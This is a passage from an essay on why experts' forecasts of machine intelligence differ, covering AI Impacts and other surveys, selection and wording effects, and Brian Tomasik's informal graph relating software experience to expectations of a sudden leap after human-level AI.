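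In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of the groups on its expert panel, which includes academic computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. It doesn't report chip engineers separately, but its result suggests that profession may matter less than one would expect. If economists and computer scientists give similar forecasts, there is no strong reason to assume that computer scientists and chip engineers would differ greatly.

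In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. AI Impacts could find this large gap because it had recorded where people studied. Detecting a modest difference between professions, such as 60 per cent of chip engineers and 50 per cent of computer scientists expecting machine intelligence by 2050, would require almost 400 replies from each profession.

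The surveys also have selection problems. About two thirds of the people Müller and Bostrom approached at the conferences on general intelligence replied, compared with 29 of the 100 most-cited authors. The conference group's median estimate was 2040, ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. People who attend a conference on building general intelligence presumably think it achievable, and those who answer a questionnaire about it may care more about the subject than those who don't.

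The wording of the question can affect forecasts even more. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could apparently do every occupation too. That 69-year gap is larger than any difference people usually have in mind when they compare engineers with programmers.

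Another survey suggests that many computer scientists think software is the limit. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?*, Goforth reproduces a *New York Times* passage reporting that more than three-quarters of respondents from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought current methods were unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. This is a judgement about methods, not about when such intelligence will arrive.

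### What AI researchers credit for past progress

AI Impacts also asked researchers to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of one input: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. In 2023 the respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least.

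This answer is surprising because machine learning researchers work mostly on algorithms, and they should have ranked algorithms first if each profession exaggerated the importance of its own work. They may be well placed to judge, since they know how often a shortage of chips has held up their experiments. Or they may be blaming the shortage they notice, as Moravec did when he was trying to get a PDP-10 to process images.

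However, the survey's hypothetical cut to computing was larger than its cut to researchers' effort. Halving researchers' effort means having 500 people instead of 1,000. For computing, the survey meant half the fall in costs on a logarithmic scale. If costs actually fell 20-fold, they would instead have fallen about 4.5-fold, so by the end of the decade a given budget would have bought less than a quarter as much computing. A fourfold cut in one input should do more damage than a twofold cut in another, even if both are equally important. The question also covers only the past decade, when computing power for AI grew very quickly.

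### Explanations other than profession

The kind of problem a person works on may affect her optimism more than whether she works on hardware or software. A programmer in speech recognition, chess or machine vision would have seen much the same steady gains as a chip engineer, while someone writing down everyday facts by hand would not. Moravec and Kurzweil fit this explanation well, but Brooks and Reddy spent their careers on robots and speech and were still sceptical.

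Knowing the obstacles in detail may also make people cautious, whatever their field. Moravec made this complaint about chip engineers, and Kurzweil made it about Lanier. If they were right, each profession would be most pessimistic about its own half of the problem, and chip engineers might seem optimistic about machine intelligence only because they underestimate the programming. Nobody has tested this, but a survey could ask both professions about hardware and software separately.

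Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft engineer, tried to test whether practical experience of software affects people's views. On his website, Reducing Suffering (2014), he plotted the opinions of about two dozen forecasters against the years each had worked on commercial software. People with long experience mostly expected AI to improve gradually once it reached the human level, while several of those who expected a sudden leap had little such experience. The difference seems to reflect how familiar people were with the brittleness of code.

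Tomasik warned against relying on his graph. He had made it in a few hours from people whose views he happened to know, and many of the numbers were guesses. He arbitrarily counted about 20 of Bill Gates's roughly 33 years of full-time work at Microsoft because so much of that work was management. His assumption that Elon Musk expected a sudden leap rested mainly on Musk's belief that human-level AI would come soon and his worry about what would follow. There were also exceptions in both directions. Richard Loosemore had written software professionally for about 30 years and expected a rapid leap, while Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, thought one very unlikely.

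The graph also shows how suddenly people expected superhuman AI to follow human-level AI, not how soon they expected human-level AI. Tomasik notes that Bostrom thought human-level AI might take up to a century but would probably lead to superhuman AI soon afterwards. Bostrom is therefore at the sudden end of the graph, although his dates were later than those of many people at the gradual end.

Age may explain part of the pattern. Tomasik observed that the groups expecting a sudden leap were mostly in their 20s and 30s, while the groups expecting gradual change had more people in their 40s and 50s. Older people have had more time to gain software experience, so the graph would slope the same way even if only age affected their views. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the graph, suggested that experience might even make people worse forecasters. Uber drivers he asked about self-driving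 cars either said they weren't worried or didn't know what he was talking about.
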